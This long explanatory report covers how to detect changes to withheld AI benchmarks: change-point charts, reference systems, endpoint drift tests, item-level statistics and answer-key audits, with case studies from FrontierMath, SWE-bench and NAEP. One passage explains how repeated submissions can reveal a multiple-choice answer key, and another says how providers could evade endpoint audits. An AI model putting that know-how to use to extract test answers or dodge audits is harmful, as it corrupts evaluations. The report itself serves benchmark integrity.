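None of the eight residuals reaches 2 standard errors, so none would stand out on its own, but their total passes the threshold at the eighth model. A second chart with the signs reversed could be used to check whether the test has become harder.

With independent, normally distributed residuals, this chart raises a false alarm about once every 340 models and takes about eight models on average to detect a shift of one standard error. But a CUSUM also accumulates any constant error in the predictions. If the tracker has overestimated the withheld test's difficulty by half a standard error, false alarms occur about once every 27 models. Entering several reasoning settings of the same AI model as separate results would cause a similar problem, since they tend to share the same residual.

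Researchers have recently applied change-point methods to AI benchmark data to study the models rather than the tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used a CUSUM to test whether a single general factor still explains most of the variation in scores on four benchmarks. It found a change in early 2024 (p = 0.004, based on 10,000 random reorderings of the series). That p-value is probably too small, because each value in the series is calculated from all the data up to that point. This makes neighbouring values similar, and random reordering destroys that similarity. If the finding is right, it also matters to trackers, because a change in how abilities correlate would make predictions from older data fail even if every test stayed the same.

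Ho and colleagues looked for a sudden acceleration in capabilities by fitting a trend with one break, whose date they also estimated from the data. On simulated data, they could detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months under moderate noise. When they simulated steady progress, however, they still found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. A tracker who tries many possible dates for a change to a test also risks finding a change that didn't happen.

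*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also studies changes in AI models, but part of its procedure would suit a tracker. When the procedure finds no drift, it reports how large a drift it could have missed. By the calculation above, a tracker with nine later models, realistic predictions and no visible shift could report only that a shift of 0.6 or more would probably have shown up.

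No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have used a drift or change-point method to look for changes in a withheld benchmark itself. Researchers have tried the parts of such a method separately, so the error rates of the combined method on real withheld tests are unknown.

### Other explanations for a shared shift

#### Specialised training

A developer that concentrates on mathematics will beat predictions on a mathematics test. Ho and colleagues found such patterns in their residuals. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can have a low index score even if it is very capable in its own field.

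A tracker should therefore sort the residuals by developer, since an easier test should raise the scores of every developer's models, while specialisation may raise only one developer's. Predicting a mathematics score from other mathematics tests also helps, and Epoch AI has a separate capability index for that subject. Neither check is conclusive if most developers start focusing on mathematics at the same time. Scores on the other mathematics tests should then rise too, but only if those tests require much the same skills as the withheld one.

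#### Leaked comparison tests

If the comparison tests leak into training data, later models look more capable than they are. The tracker then predicts withheld scores that are too high. This makes an unchanged withheld test appear harder and can hide a correction that made the test easier.

Ho and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing recent benchmarks on which a leading developer had publicly reported a score with those on which none had. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the first set, but the difference was not statistically significant. If real, it would still matter to a tracker, because it equals roughly 3 points on the current index, enough to move the expected log-odds by about 0.2 on a test with WeirdML's slope and 0.6 on one with ARC-AGI's. That is as large as the smaller shifts in the table of required models.

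#### Saturation

Saturated comparison tests cause the opposite error. Because these tests can hardly distinguish the best models, the tracker underestimates the newest ones, which then do better than expected on a harder withheld test. All the strong later models share this error, so it closely resembles a change to the withheld test.

Early scores on a hard test can mislead in the same direction. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had scored well on them yet. A tracker who fitted Tier 4's difficulty when most models scored below 10% might have seen later models beat the predictions even if the test had not been corrected.

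The best protection is to use comparison tests on which the models score in the middle range. Epoch AI includes an AI model in its index only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%. It also keeps that model's more extreme scores, but a tracker could leave them out and see whether the shift remains.

Saturation of the withheld test itself is harder to work around. GPT-6 Astra's score of 40 out of 41 on Tier 4 has log-odds of 3.7, with a standard error of about 1, and a perfect score would have infinite log-odds. Scores this high are therefore almost useless for detecting small changes in the test.

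#### Several tests revised at once

The comparison tests may change at the same time as the withheld one. If tests with half the weight in the prediction become easier by as much as the withheld one, the tracker detects only about half of the shift. If all of them do, it detects none of the shift and attributes the whole gain to the models.

Comparing FrontierMath's Tier 4 with its base set, Tiers 1–3, would have hidden part of the change, because Epoch AI released corrections to both sets on the same day. Tiers 1–3 would otherwise seem to be the ideal predictor of Tier 4, since they have the same custodian, subject and answer format. An upgrade to software that runs many benchmarks, or a new version of a language model that grades several of them, could also hide part of a change by affecting both tests at once.

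Using tests from different custodians reduces this risk, but the choice is limited. In Costa's selective audit of evidence on AI progress, 52 of the 71 quantitative results came from METR's time-horizon programme. A tracker can also recalculate the shift without each custodian's tests in turn. If the shift disappears when one custodian's tests are left out, those tests may have changed.

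## Scoring the same systems again

A tracker who compares a withheld test with other tests has to estimate how capable each new model is, and an error in that estimate can look like a change to the test. The tracker can avoid this problem by scoring one fixed system, called a reference system, before and after the suspected change.

A reference system can be a file of stored answers, an open-weight model run with fixed settings, or a commercial model reached through its provider's interface:

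| Reference system | Changes it can reveal | What else could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answers | Answer key, grader | A grader that gives varying verdicts |
| Open-weight model | Items, answer key, grader, harness | The same, plus luck in answering and different serving software |
| Commercial model | Items, answer key, grader, harness | All of these, plus a change in the model itself |

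### Regrading stored answers

Suppose an evaluator keeps every answer a model gave in May and regrades them in November with the current grader and answer keys. The model doesn't run again, so random variation in its answers can't affect the scores. If the grader is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for the same answer and key, even one changed verdict shows that the key or the grader has changed.

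A grader that seems deterministic may still give different verdicts on the same answers. FrontierMath's answers are small programs with a 30-second limit, so one that passed before could fail on a slow computer. A language model used as a grader may also give a different verdict the second time. The evaluator can measure this variation by grading the same file twice on the same day. If 1% of verdicts differ, about three will change in a file of 285 answers even when nobody has changed the test.

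Some tests don't allow regrading. In tau-bench, a second language model plays the customer, and Epoch AI warns that the choice of this model can have a sizable effect on the score. Regrading an old transcript can't show the effect of a new customer model, because the new customer might have said something else after the first message.

Stored answers can also miss a change. If a custodian corrects a key from 7 to 8, a model that answered 5 fails both times. If a model has a 50% chance of having given the answer that a repaired key accepts, its stored answers have a 50% chance of revealing one repair and a 97% chance of revealing at least one of five. Storing answers from several strong models improves the odds. The stored answers should include wrong ones, since only those can reveal that a grader has become more lenient.

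### Running an open-weight model again

Rerunning the whole test also exposes changes to the items and the harness. An open-weight model works well for this because an evaluator can keep its own copy indefinitely. To keep the settings the same, the evaluator records and reuses the model file, its numerical precision, the software that runs it, the prompt template, the sampling settings and the token limit.

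Two such runs will still differ. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) that the probabilities a model assigns to its next token fluctuate between identical requests. One reason is that a server usually processes several requests together, and the other requests in the batch affect the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors.

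Researchers have much less control when they rent the model from a hosting company. Epoch AI tested several open-weight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant and averaging four runs. Every model's scores varied between providers. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* shows the widest gap for GLM-4.6, which scored around 80% through Together and through Fireworks' own interface, but below 40% through Mancer and AtlasCloud.

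Failed requests probably explain much of that gap. Epoch AI retried errors up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. Some providers limited the rate of requests, returned empty responses, or cut responses off before the advertised limit. Failed requests alone would lower a model's score from 80% to below 40% only if more than half of all requests failed. Epoch AI normally resolves such errors before publishing a score on its benchmarking hub, so its public results should be less affected than this experiment suggests.

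Other faults are harder to spot. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock through the intermediary OpenRouter, Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at all three reasoning levels. Providers also served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix such bugs over time, so a model may later score higher than its reference score from launch week even though neither the model nor the test has changed.

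The developer's own interface could serve as a standard for comparison, but Epoch AI notes that it often offers weaker data security than third-party ones. An evaluator with a private test may therefore avoid it. Running the model on the evaluator's own computers solves both problems, but the evaluator must buy or rent enough of them.

The reference model also has to be good enough for a repair to raise its score. A small open-weight model that solves almost nothing on FrontierMath's Tier 4 would be cheap to run, but its score might hardly have changed after the June 2026 correction.

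### Who can submit a reference system

Only the custodian of a fully withheld test, or an evaluator working with the custodian, can run these checks, so an outsider can at most propose a reference system and ask for both scores.

Outsiders have more freedom with tests that withhold only the answers. If CritPt's official grading server accepts submissions from the public, an outsider could run an open-weight model once, save its answers, and submit the same file every few months. A different score for the identical file would suggest that the answer key or grader had changed.

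Custodians have good reason to limit submissions, because every score reveals some information about the answers. On a test of 41 multiple-choice questions with four options each, someone could submit a full set of answers, then change one answer from A to B and submit again. If the score falls, A was right, and if it rises, B is right. If it stays the same, trying C shows whether the answer is C or D. Repeating this for every question reveals the entire key in at most 83 submissions, including the first. Open-ended questions are safer, but repeated submissions still let a developer check its guesses.

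Custodians also limit submissions because each new run takes computing time and may expose the items to a provider again. Neither reason applies much to a file of answers that never changes. As long as the test stays the same, the sender learns nothing new by resubmitting that file. A custodian could therefore exempt a few such files from its submission limit at little risk.

### Whether a commercial model is still the same

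Commercial models are convenient references because they already have old scores, but a provider can change what it serves under the same name. In the best-known study of this, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks, including a drop in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. They also asked unchanged versions the same questions twice. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* gives the resulting rates of disagreement as 2.8% and 7.0%, far too low to explain the drop in accuracy.

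More recent models can change in the same way. The same paper cites a 2026 study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. In long conversations, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests.

Providers sometimes change a model by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. If the success rate on those requests had fallen from 80% to 60%, the model's overall score would have dropped by 3.2 points, which is too little to notice in a single run of a small test.

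#### Testing the endpoint separately

An evaluator can monitor the endpoint, the particular service that answers requests for a model, without using the withheld items. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample problem. The evaluator sends the same prompts on two occasions and tests whether both sets of responses could have come from the same probability distribution.

A much cheaper method, logprob tracking, uses the log probabilities that some providers return with the text. On each of two dates, the evaluator sends the single letter "x" several times and asks for one token of output each time. For each possible token, the evaluator averages the log probabilities on each date and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the test statistic. The evaluator then shuffles the requests between the two dates many times, recomputing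 the statistic after each shuffle. If few shuffles produce a value as large as the original, the evaluator concludes that the endpoint changed.

Chauvin and colleagues compared three methods on 290 altered copies of five small open-weight models. They made the copies by retraining the models slightly, adding noise to their parameters or deleting some parameters. Accuracy here is the chance that a method gives a changed copy a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs assume hourly checks at OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices.

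| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token responses to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |
| Repeated exam questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Logprob tracking | Probabilities of the first token | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The top two accuracies have overlapping error bars, but the difference in cost is clear. The low cost let Chauvin and colleagues check 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. At six of the ten providers, which ran 147 of those endpoints, they found 36 likely changes in about 31 endpoint-years. That averages slightly more than one change per endpoint per year, ranging from 0.8 at Chutes to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes occur at random at the average rate, an endpoint has a 44% chance of at least one within six months.

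Most endpoints don't return log probabilities; on OpenRouter, only 23% of the reachable ones did. For the rest, Chauvin and colleagues developed a method that needs only the text. It uses short inputs for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. With the temperature (the setting for randomness) at its minimum, a tiny change in a model's parameters can change its first token on these inputs, whereas on ordinary inputs the first token nearly always stays the same. The evaluator finds near-ties by sending random inputs three times each and keeping those that get different answers. On most commercial endpoints, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later, the evaluator sends the chosen inputs again and checks whether the mix of answers has changed.

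#### What a changed or unchanged endpoint implies

A reference score can still be useful after an alarm. Logprob tracking can detect a single step of retraining, but it can't distinguish retraining from new hardware or software. Many of these changes should have little effect on a benchmark score. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that quantized models, which store their parameters at lower precision to save money, scored almost the same as the originals on several common benchmarks. Benchmarks are therefore poor at exposing this kind of substitution, but the substitution would also rarely produce a false sign that the test had changed.

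The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence than it appears. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to three unofficial resellers of commercial models, warns that passing the test doesn't show that a reseller is serving the model faithfully, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Methods that examine only the first token would also miss a provider cutting long answers short, one of the faults Epoch AI found, which could considerably lower the score on a hard test.

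*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) adds that a provider can evade detection by substituting another model only some of the time, or by treating recognisable benchmark questions differently. A custodian using a commercial model as a reference should therefore monitor the endpoint, check answer lengths, and use models from several providers. If five models from different companies all gain 10 points in the same month, a change to the test is a much more likely explanation than five separate changes to the models.

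### How small a shift a rerun can detect

A rerun uses the same systems on the same items, so the evaluator can pair the results. For each item and system, the evaluator takes the result after the suspected change and subtracts the result before it, then averages the differences. An item's difficulty affects both results equally, so it cancels out.

The remaining noise comes from systems that pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. If a system passes an item with probability p, its run variance on that item is p(1−p). Call the average over all items and systems v. With n items, m systems and r runs of each system on each side, the standard error of the average difference is:

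SE = √(2v/(n·m·r))

The 2 is there because both sides contribute noise. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level as in the previous section, the limit is:

smallest detectable shift = 2.8 × √(2v/(n·m·r))

The evaluator can estimate v by running a system twice on an unchanged test. Two runs disagree on an item with probability 2p(1−p), so v is half the share of items on which they disagree. A v of 0.1 means that one item in five changes between identical runs. With that value, the smallest detectable shifts, in percentage points, are:

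| Runs on each side | 285 items | 41 items |
|---|---|---|
| One system, once | 7.4 | 19.6 |
| Five systems, once each | 3.3 | 8.7 |
| Five systems, three times each | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Five systems, ten times each | 1.0 | 2.8 |

Quadrupling the number of runs both before and after the change halves the smallest detectable shift. If each of the five systems has only one run from before the change, no number of later runs can bring it below 6.2 points for 41 items or 2.3 points for 285. A custodian who plans to revise a test should therefore store several runs first, because nobody can make more once the old version is gone.

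A correction as large as FrontierMath's in June 2026 would show up in a single rerun of one strong system. The two repairs of January 2026 were far smaller. If the faulty grader had rejected all the answers it affected, the five entries known to have benefited gained an average of 1.4 items, or 2.9 points on the 48-item test. One rerun of each entry would detect only shifts above 8.1 points. Ten runs on each side of the comparison would lower that threshold to 2.6 points, just enough to detect the 2.9-point gain. Regrading the stored answers would have revealed the grader repair immediately and at almost no cost.

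Item-level results can also reveal changes that the average misses. Suppose all five systems fail an item before the change and pass it afterwards. If the test was unchanged and each system had an even chance of passing on every run, the chance of this pattern would be 1 in 1,024 for that item, and at most about 4% for at least one item on a 41-item test. Yet the pattern moves the average by only 2.4 points, which seems, from the table, too small to detect even with ten runs of each system.

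The formula relies on a normal approximation, which can be poor in small samples. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) used a similar formula to plan checks for leaked test items. The sample sizes it gave were too small in all nine settings that had passed validity checks, while simulating the planned test gave safer ones. An evaluator with 41 items and a few runs would do well to simulate too.

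### The 1986 reading test

People can't serve as fixed reference systems because they learn and age. School assessments therefore give the old and new versions of a test to equivalent samples of pupils at the same time, a method statisticians call a bridge study. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that any difference between the samples' results, beyond statistical variation, then comes from the change in procedure.

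The best-known case began when NAEP's 1986 reading scores fell so sharply among 17-year-olds that officials didn't believe them. *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988) reports that they were doubtful partly because the scores of 13-year-olds and the results in other subjects looked normal. Officials also asked test publishers and state authorities about their own reading tests, and none had seen a similar decline.

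These comparisons made a real collapse unlikely but didn't identify the cause. NAEP's staff ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. They also considered whether the space shuttle Challenger's explosion, which happened on a testing day, had upset the pupils. The assessment itself had changed in several ways since 1984, but Beaton and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell from the existing data how much those changes had affected the scores.

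A separate panel of 15 experts, which Haertel chaired, also blamed the test. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) lists suspected causes, including a testing date 22 days earlier than in 1984 and a longer list of background questions. The panel thought such changes might have hurt weaker pupils most, because the gap between low and high scorers had widened. One member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, argued instead that the decline was real and reflected changes in teaching, such as a move away from phonics.

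To settle the matter, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 versions to samples of pupils in 1988. Because the pupils came from the same population in the same year, a difference between the versions could not come from a change in how well children read. Zwick, Beaton and colleagues (1990) analysed the results in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* and named the changed context of the questions as the probable cause. According to Haertel, the same item can be harder in another part of the booklet or after different items.

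The experiment did not entirely rule out Chall's view. Average reading ability seems to have slipped a little at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, as Rothman reported. But it was back at the 1984 level by 1988, which is hard to explain if the cause was a lasting change in how schools taught reading. The experiment also could not recreate every condition of 1986, so its estimate of the test's effect assumes that the two versions differed by about as much in 1988 as in 1986.

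NAEP afterwards kept its long-term trend assessment strictly separate from the main one. Kolen's *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* describes how the trend assessment reused the same booklets and procedures while the main assessment followed changes in the curriculum. When NAEP had to update the trend assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures in parallel. The results differed by only a few points, according to Haertel, and the series could continue.

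### METR's two scores for Claude Opus 4.5

An evaluator can run the same AI model on both versions of a test. METR did this with Claude Opus 4.5 when it revised its task suite. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite and, in January 2026, 5 hours 20 minutes on the revised one.

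The horizon rose by 11% without any new model. Random variation between runs and the new tasks may each account for some of the difference, but one model's two scores aren't enough to separate their effects. Either way, a tracker who mixed the two versions would count the difference as progress. A later model that reached 640 minutes on the revised suite would have doubled Opus 4.5's horizon on that suite, but would appear to have increased it 2.2 times if compared with the old figure.

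Costa found that the revision also widened the gaps between systems, so raising every old horizon by 11% wouldn't correct the series. No one could have detected the wider gaps from Opus 4.5 alone.

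## Finding faulty items from response patterns and expert audits

A custodian can show outsiders the results for each item, not just an average, without giving the test away. These results can be a table with a row for each AI model, a numbered column for each item, and a 1 or 0 for each pass or fail. A developer learns almost nothing about the questions from such a table, but it can show which items have odd response patterns. By comparing two versions of the table, an outsider can also see which items the custodian altered.

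### Items that weak models pass and strong models fail

Strong models should pass an item more often than weak ones do. The item-rest correlation measures whether they do. For item j, it is the correlation, across models, between the result on that item and the score on all the others:

r_j = corr(X_j, S − X_j)

X_j is 1 if the model passes item j and 0 if it fails, and S is the total number of items the model passes. A negative value means that models that pass the item tend to do worse on the rest of the test.

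In this invented example, item 6 has a wrong answer key:

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Passes on items 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | −0.62 | |

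The answer key for item 6 is wrong. Models A, B and C answered the item correctly and were marked wrong, while D and F passed because they made the same mistake as the key. E made a different mistake and also failed. The two models that passed item 6 solved an average of 1 of the other five items, while the four that failed it solved an average of 3.25.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) explains why a negative correlation between an item and the rest is suspicious. People who rank models by average score assume that a model's total score contains all the information the results hold about its ability. If so, the Rasch model must hold, and the chance of passing any item rises with ability. Two quantities that both rise with ability can't have a negative covariance, so no item should correlate negatively with the rest.

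They also give a formula for the simpler item-total correlation, which uses the whole score S:

Cov(X_j, S) = Var(X_j) + Σ Cov(X_j, X_k), summed over all other items k

The first term is the item's own variance, which is positive and can hide a fault. In the example, using the total score weakens the correlation for item 6 from −0.62 to −0.40. Leaving the item out of the total removes this term, though doing so makes little difference on a test with hundreds of items.

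Negative correlations can have causes other than wrong keys. One prompt in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, uses "bird" as slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored higher.

The correlation could also be low by chance, especially with few models. If the two passes on item 6 were randomly distributed among the models, a correlation this low would occur 2 times in 15. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training provide less independent evidence.

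They tested the approach on nine public benchmarks, with results from 40 to 91 models on each. They chose items for review by their average tetrachoric correlation with the other items, which treats every pass or fail as an underlying continuous score cut off at a threshold. Experts then examined the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the experts confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 items (84%).

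That measures precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, not how many faulty items the method missed. Truong and colleagues examined missed items separately on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in which an earlier study had marked 88 of 997 items as invalid. Their three statistical signals flagged different invalid items, and none flagged all of them. The expert review also found 16 faults that the earlier study had missed.

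The method has a serious gap on very hard tests. If every model fails an item, its scores don't vary, so its correlation is undefined. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) pooled 127 runs and found that no model had solved 125 of the 290 private items in Tiers 1–3. The method could not have flagged any of those 125, which would include any impossible items.

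### Comparing the tables of two versions

Suppose the custodian corrects the key for item 6 and regrades the stored answers. A, B and C now pass the item, while D and F now fail it. The average score rises only from 47% to 50%, because the three gains and two losses nearly cancel out. But five of the six results in item 6's column changed and no others did, so an outsider with both tables can immediately see which item was altered.

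The item-rest correlation is also a hint about the kind of change. Its rise here from −0.62 to 0.88 is what one would expect from a repair, while the opposite change would more likely mean that the custodian had introduced a fault.

If the custodian reruns the models instead of regrading, some results will also change by chance, so the tracker should start with the columns where the most models' results changed in the same direction.

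This works only if each item keeps its number. If the custodian renumbers the items, the tracker can try to match columns by their patterns of passes and fails, but it can't tell apart items that every model fails. It also can't detect a change to an item that every model fails both before and after the change. If the two tables cover different models, the tracker has to compare item difficulties instead, which requires anchors.

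### Strong models that disagree with the answer key

A column of zeros in the pass/fail table could mean that ten models gave ten different answers or that all ten gave the same one. The second case is much more suspicious, because the models may be right and the answer key wrong. The tracker needs the models' responses to tell the two cases apart.

Agreement is particularly informative when an answer is hard to guess. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that the benchmark's answers are large numbers or complex mathematical objects, which a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing correctly. If two models submit the same rejected answer, they have probably followed similar reasoning, whether or not it was sound.

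A preprint of 1 December 2026 applied this idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder gave 5,406 questions to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. On 69 questions, all 12 models chose the same answer, which differed from the answer key.

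The key was wrong in 63 of these cases, and the other 6 remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and the experts preferred a third answer on the other. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had covered 34 of the 63, while the other 29 depend on Yue and Vance's findings.

At least 91% of the disputed keys were wrong, but the test missed most of the known faults. MMLU-Redux had corrected 85 keys in this set of questions, and the 12 models' answers unanimously contradicted only 34 of them, or 40%. If those 85 are typical of all the wrong keys, the 63 that Yue and Vance found suggest a total of about 160, or 3% of the questions.

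#### When models share a mistake

Models can also agree because they make the same mistake. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined three models on MMStar, a multiple-choice test about images. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. Shuffling the pairing between questions reduced this to 26–27%.

The problem can be severe on hard tests. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) collected eight candidate answers to each of a set of medical questions. When all eight agreed, the answer was wrong 13–22% of the time on three benchmarks and 79% of the time on MedXpertQA, a much harder one. Some of the models in the study were small, so leading models may do better.

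How strongly a dispute suggests a wrong key depends on how often disputes come from wrong keys and how often they come from mistakes the models share. Suppose 3% of the keys are wrong and the models unanimously find the right answer on 40% of those items. The models would then correctly dispute 1.2% of the test. On MMLU, unjustified disputes were at most 6 in 5,406, or 0.1%. If the models all made the same mistake on 5% of the sound items in a harder test, and justified disputes stayed at 1.2%, about 80% of the disputes would be false alarms.

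FrontierMath may have at least one such item. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a contributor suggests that models get his unsolved problem wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. An auditor who treated the models' most common answer as correct could easily have marked his answer key as wrong.

Using models from different developers helps reduce false alarms, since they don't always agree. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) found that leading models with comparable accuracy still disagree on 16–38% of items in two benchmarks. Challenging an agreed answer with contrary evidence also helps a little. In *Unanimously Wrong*, retrieved counter-evidence overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong consensuses and only 3.3–5.5% of the correct ones. Because most wrong consensuses survived, such challenges can set the order in which experts check disputes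 but can't replace the experts.

#### When an item is merely hard

An item that every model fails may be faulty or just difficult. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimated how often each is the case in VQA v2, a public set of questions about pictures in which ten people answered each question. It counted an official answer as disputed when at most four of the ten gave it. Among questions with numerical answers, 20% had disputed answers overall, compared with 52% of those that every model failed. An item that every model fails is therefore worth checking, but nearly half of the numerical questions that every model failed showed no sign of a fault by this measure.

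The study also looked at AdVQA, whose creators kept questions because they had fooled models. Contrary to expectation, it found fewer disputed answers there than in VQA v2.

A sound item can also correlate negatively with the rest of the test because it requires a different skill. In Epoch AI's pooled FrontierMath runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other group of runs had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to the agent's access to web search, which the others lacked. If an otherwise weaker model with web search had solved those problems, their item-rest correlations could have looked alarming even though the problems were sound. Someone who can read the item therefore has to decide whether it is faulty.

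### How far auditors disagree

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes one of the most thorough audits of this kind. In July 2026, the company reviewed the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a test in which models write code for real software projects. An automated filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests used for grading, and flagged 286 tasks. Two groups then reviewed those 286 in parallel:

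| | Agents and a researcher | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | AI agents ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision | Five engineers per task formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis |
| Tasks marked faulty | 200 (27.4% of the benchmark) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Tests that let incomplete work pass | 4.1% of the benchmark | 9.4%, counting the most common human label |

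The totals imply that the two reviews gave the same verdict on at least 163 of the 286 tasks (57%) and at most 237 (83%). The maximum assumes that the engineers confirmed all 200 tasks the agents flagged, and the minimum assumes the smallest overlap the totals allow. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the agreement as 74%, but in OpenAI's account that figure refers to the types of fault.

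Some of the faults are hard to dispute. The Decoder describes a task whose instructions ask for one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Reviewers are more likely to disagree about tests that check too little, because they have to decide how complete a solution should be.

OpenAI had a stake in the outcome. According to The Decoder, its Codex agent with GPT-5.5 scored only 31 on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests. But the engineers marked more tasks as faulty than the agents did, and OpenAI had recommended the benchmark earlier in the year. Its overall estimate of 30% seems reasonable given these two reviews, though neither group examined the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

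An auditor who reads only the questions and answer keys may also miss faults. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions with sample responses. Human reviewers found about 30 of the questions invalid, and 93% of those had grading problems. In one case, the grader accepted $7 but not $7.00. Such faults are much easier to find when the auditor can see a correct response that the grader rejected. When o1 had the responses, 98% of the questions it called invalid were in fact invalid.

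### Why FrontierMath's first estimate was too low

The estimate of 1 faulty problem in 20, published in November 2024, came from second reviews of a random subsample. According to systems-analysis.ru, a secondary source, these reviews covered 35 problems and found 2 wrong answers and 6 problems with missing assumptions. If that is right, two things could have made the estimate too low.

Two errors in 35 problems is 6%, but with such a small sample the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 2% to 19%. The rate also depends on what counts as an error. A missing assumption can be fatal, because it may change the correct answer. If the 6 problems with missing assumptions were separate from the 2 with wrong answers, 8 of the 35 had some fault, or 23%, with a plausible range of 12% to 39%. That range includes the one-third rate at which Epoch AI's AI-assisted review later flagged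 fatal errors.

Besiroglu and colleagues had expert mathematicians review every problem before release. But these problems typically take a specialist hours or days to solve, and a reviewer who checks the author's solution instead of solving the problem from scratch can easily accept a hidden assumption the author made.

Epoch AI remained optimistic about the error rate for some time. In October 2025, it gave its original estimate as 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, and used 10% as a conservative figure. It also guessed that models of the time could solve at most 70% of the problems, even with many attempts. That left 20% that it considered sound but probably too hard for those models.

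Some of that 20% were probably faulty instead. No model had solved 125 of the 290 private items in Tiers 1–3, and in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 of all 300 items in those tiers. These two groups may differ despite their similar size, since models may have solved some of the faulty items and failed many sound ones. Item-level results would show how far the groups overlap.

Model runs exposed some of the faults before the large review. While evaluating GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found the two Tier 4 faults that it repaired in January 2026. In May, it announced that most of the flags from its AI-assisted review seemed valid, but it didn't say in the notice which models took part or what they had seen.

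The final figure of 42% was higher than the third that the AI-assisted review had flagged by May, but that review was still under way and may have flagged more problems later. Human checkers may also have found faults that the models had missed, or counted less serious ones. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical", so they may have been easy to overlook but enough to make a correct answer fail.

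### Choosing what to audit

Auditors often begin with the items that models fail, since a wrong answer key can cause correct answers to be marked as failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 were flawed, but that rate can't be applied to the other 362 tasks.

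Auditing only failures also pushes scores up. Suppose a test has 100 items, of which 10 reject every answer and 10 accept every answer. A model that solves 60% of sound items passes 48 of the 80 sound items and all 10 that accept every answer, so it scores 58%. If the custodian repairs only the items that reject every answer, the model passes 6 of those and scores 64%. The repair has doubled the error, from 2 points below the model's true rate to 4 points above it.

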